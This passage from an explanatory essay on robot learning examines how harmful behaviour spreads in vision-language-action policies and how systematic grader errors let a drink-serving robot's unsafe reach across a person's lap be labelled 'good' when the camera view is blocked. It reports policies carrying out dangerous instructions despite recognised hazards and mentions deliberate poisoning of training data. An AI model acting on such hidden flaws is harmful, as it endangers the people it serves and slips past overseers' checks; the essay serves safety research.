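The evidence is mixed. The shared starting model is a reason to expect some spread beyond the labelled cases, but the link between what a VLA's language network has learned and how the robot moves is often weak. Lian and colleagues found that ordinary robot training left their baseline VLA unable to hold a coherent conversation. In *HazardArena*, a separate vision-language model recognised every electrical and fire hazard, while the robot policies carried out dangerous instructions anyway. If knowledge of danger has so little influence on movement, a general tendency toward harm may not have much either.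 This is little reassurance, however, because developers are working to strengthen that link so that robots follow instructions better.

Betley's result with the security class also suggests that flagging bad movements as mistakes in the training data might keep the network from learning a broader lesson from them. Nobody seems to have tested this on a robot either.

### Wrong labels

People and critics sometimes label actions wrongly, but training can tolerate many errors if they are random. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues found that a network could still recognise more than 90% of handwritten digits after training on data with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The random labels favoured no particular digit, so their effects mostly cancelled out. Similarly, in robotics, OSIL tolerates some ordinary runs in its bad set.

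Systematic labelling errors don't cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings show the drink robot going around the chair and 20 show it reaching across the person's lap. In half of each group, the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the person. The table compares the effects of two sets of labels, each with ten errors, on a conditioned policy that fits the data perfectly and is asked for "good" behaviour.

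| Labels | Reaches across, clear view | Reaches across, blocked view |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% |
| Each label has a 10% chance of being wrong | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Graders miss every reach they can't see | 0% | 20% |

With random errors, 72 of the safe recordings and 2 of the bad ones get the label "good", so the robot reaches across the lap in 2 out of 74 servings. With systematic errors, all 50 recordings with a blocked view get the label "good", including 10 reaches across the lap, so the labels have no effect when the view is blocked.

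More graders would reduce only the random errors. If five people each label a recording wrongly 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong in 32% of cases. But if all five watch the same video with a blocked view, they will all miss the same reaches. More recordings don't help either, because they only reinforce the wrong rule in the policy.

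Many of the errors described earlier are of this kind, such as critics counting a detour as progress and graders tolerating rolling stops. Someone can also plant bad examples in a dataset on purpose. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that this can work even when training adjusts only a small part of a VLA.

Developers often check labels by measuring how well the graders agree. This detects random errors but not shared ones, because if five graders all miss the same reach, they still agree perfectly. To find shared errors, developers need evidence the graders didn't have, such as footage from a second camera on the other side of the chair or an account from the person sitting in it.
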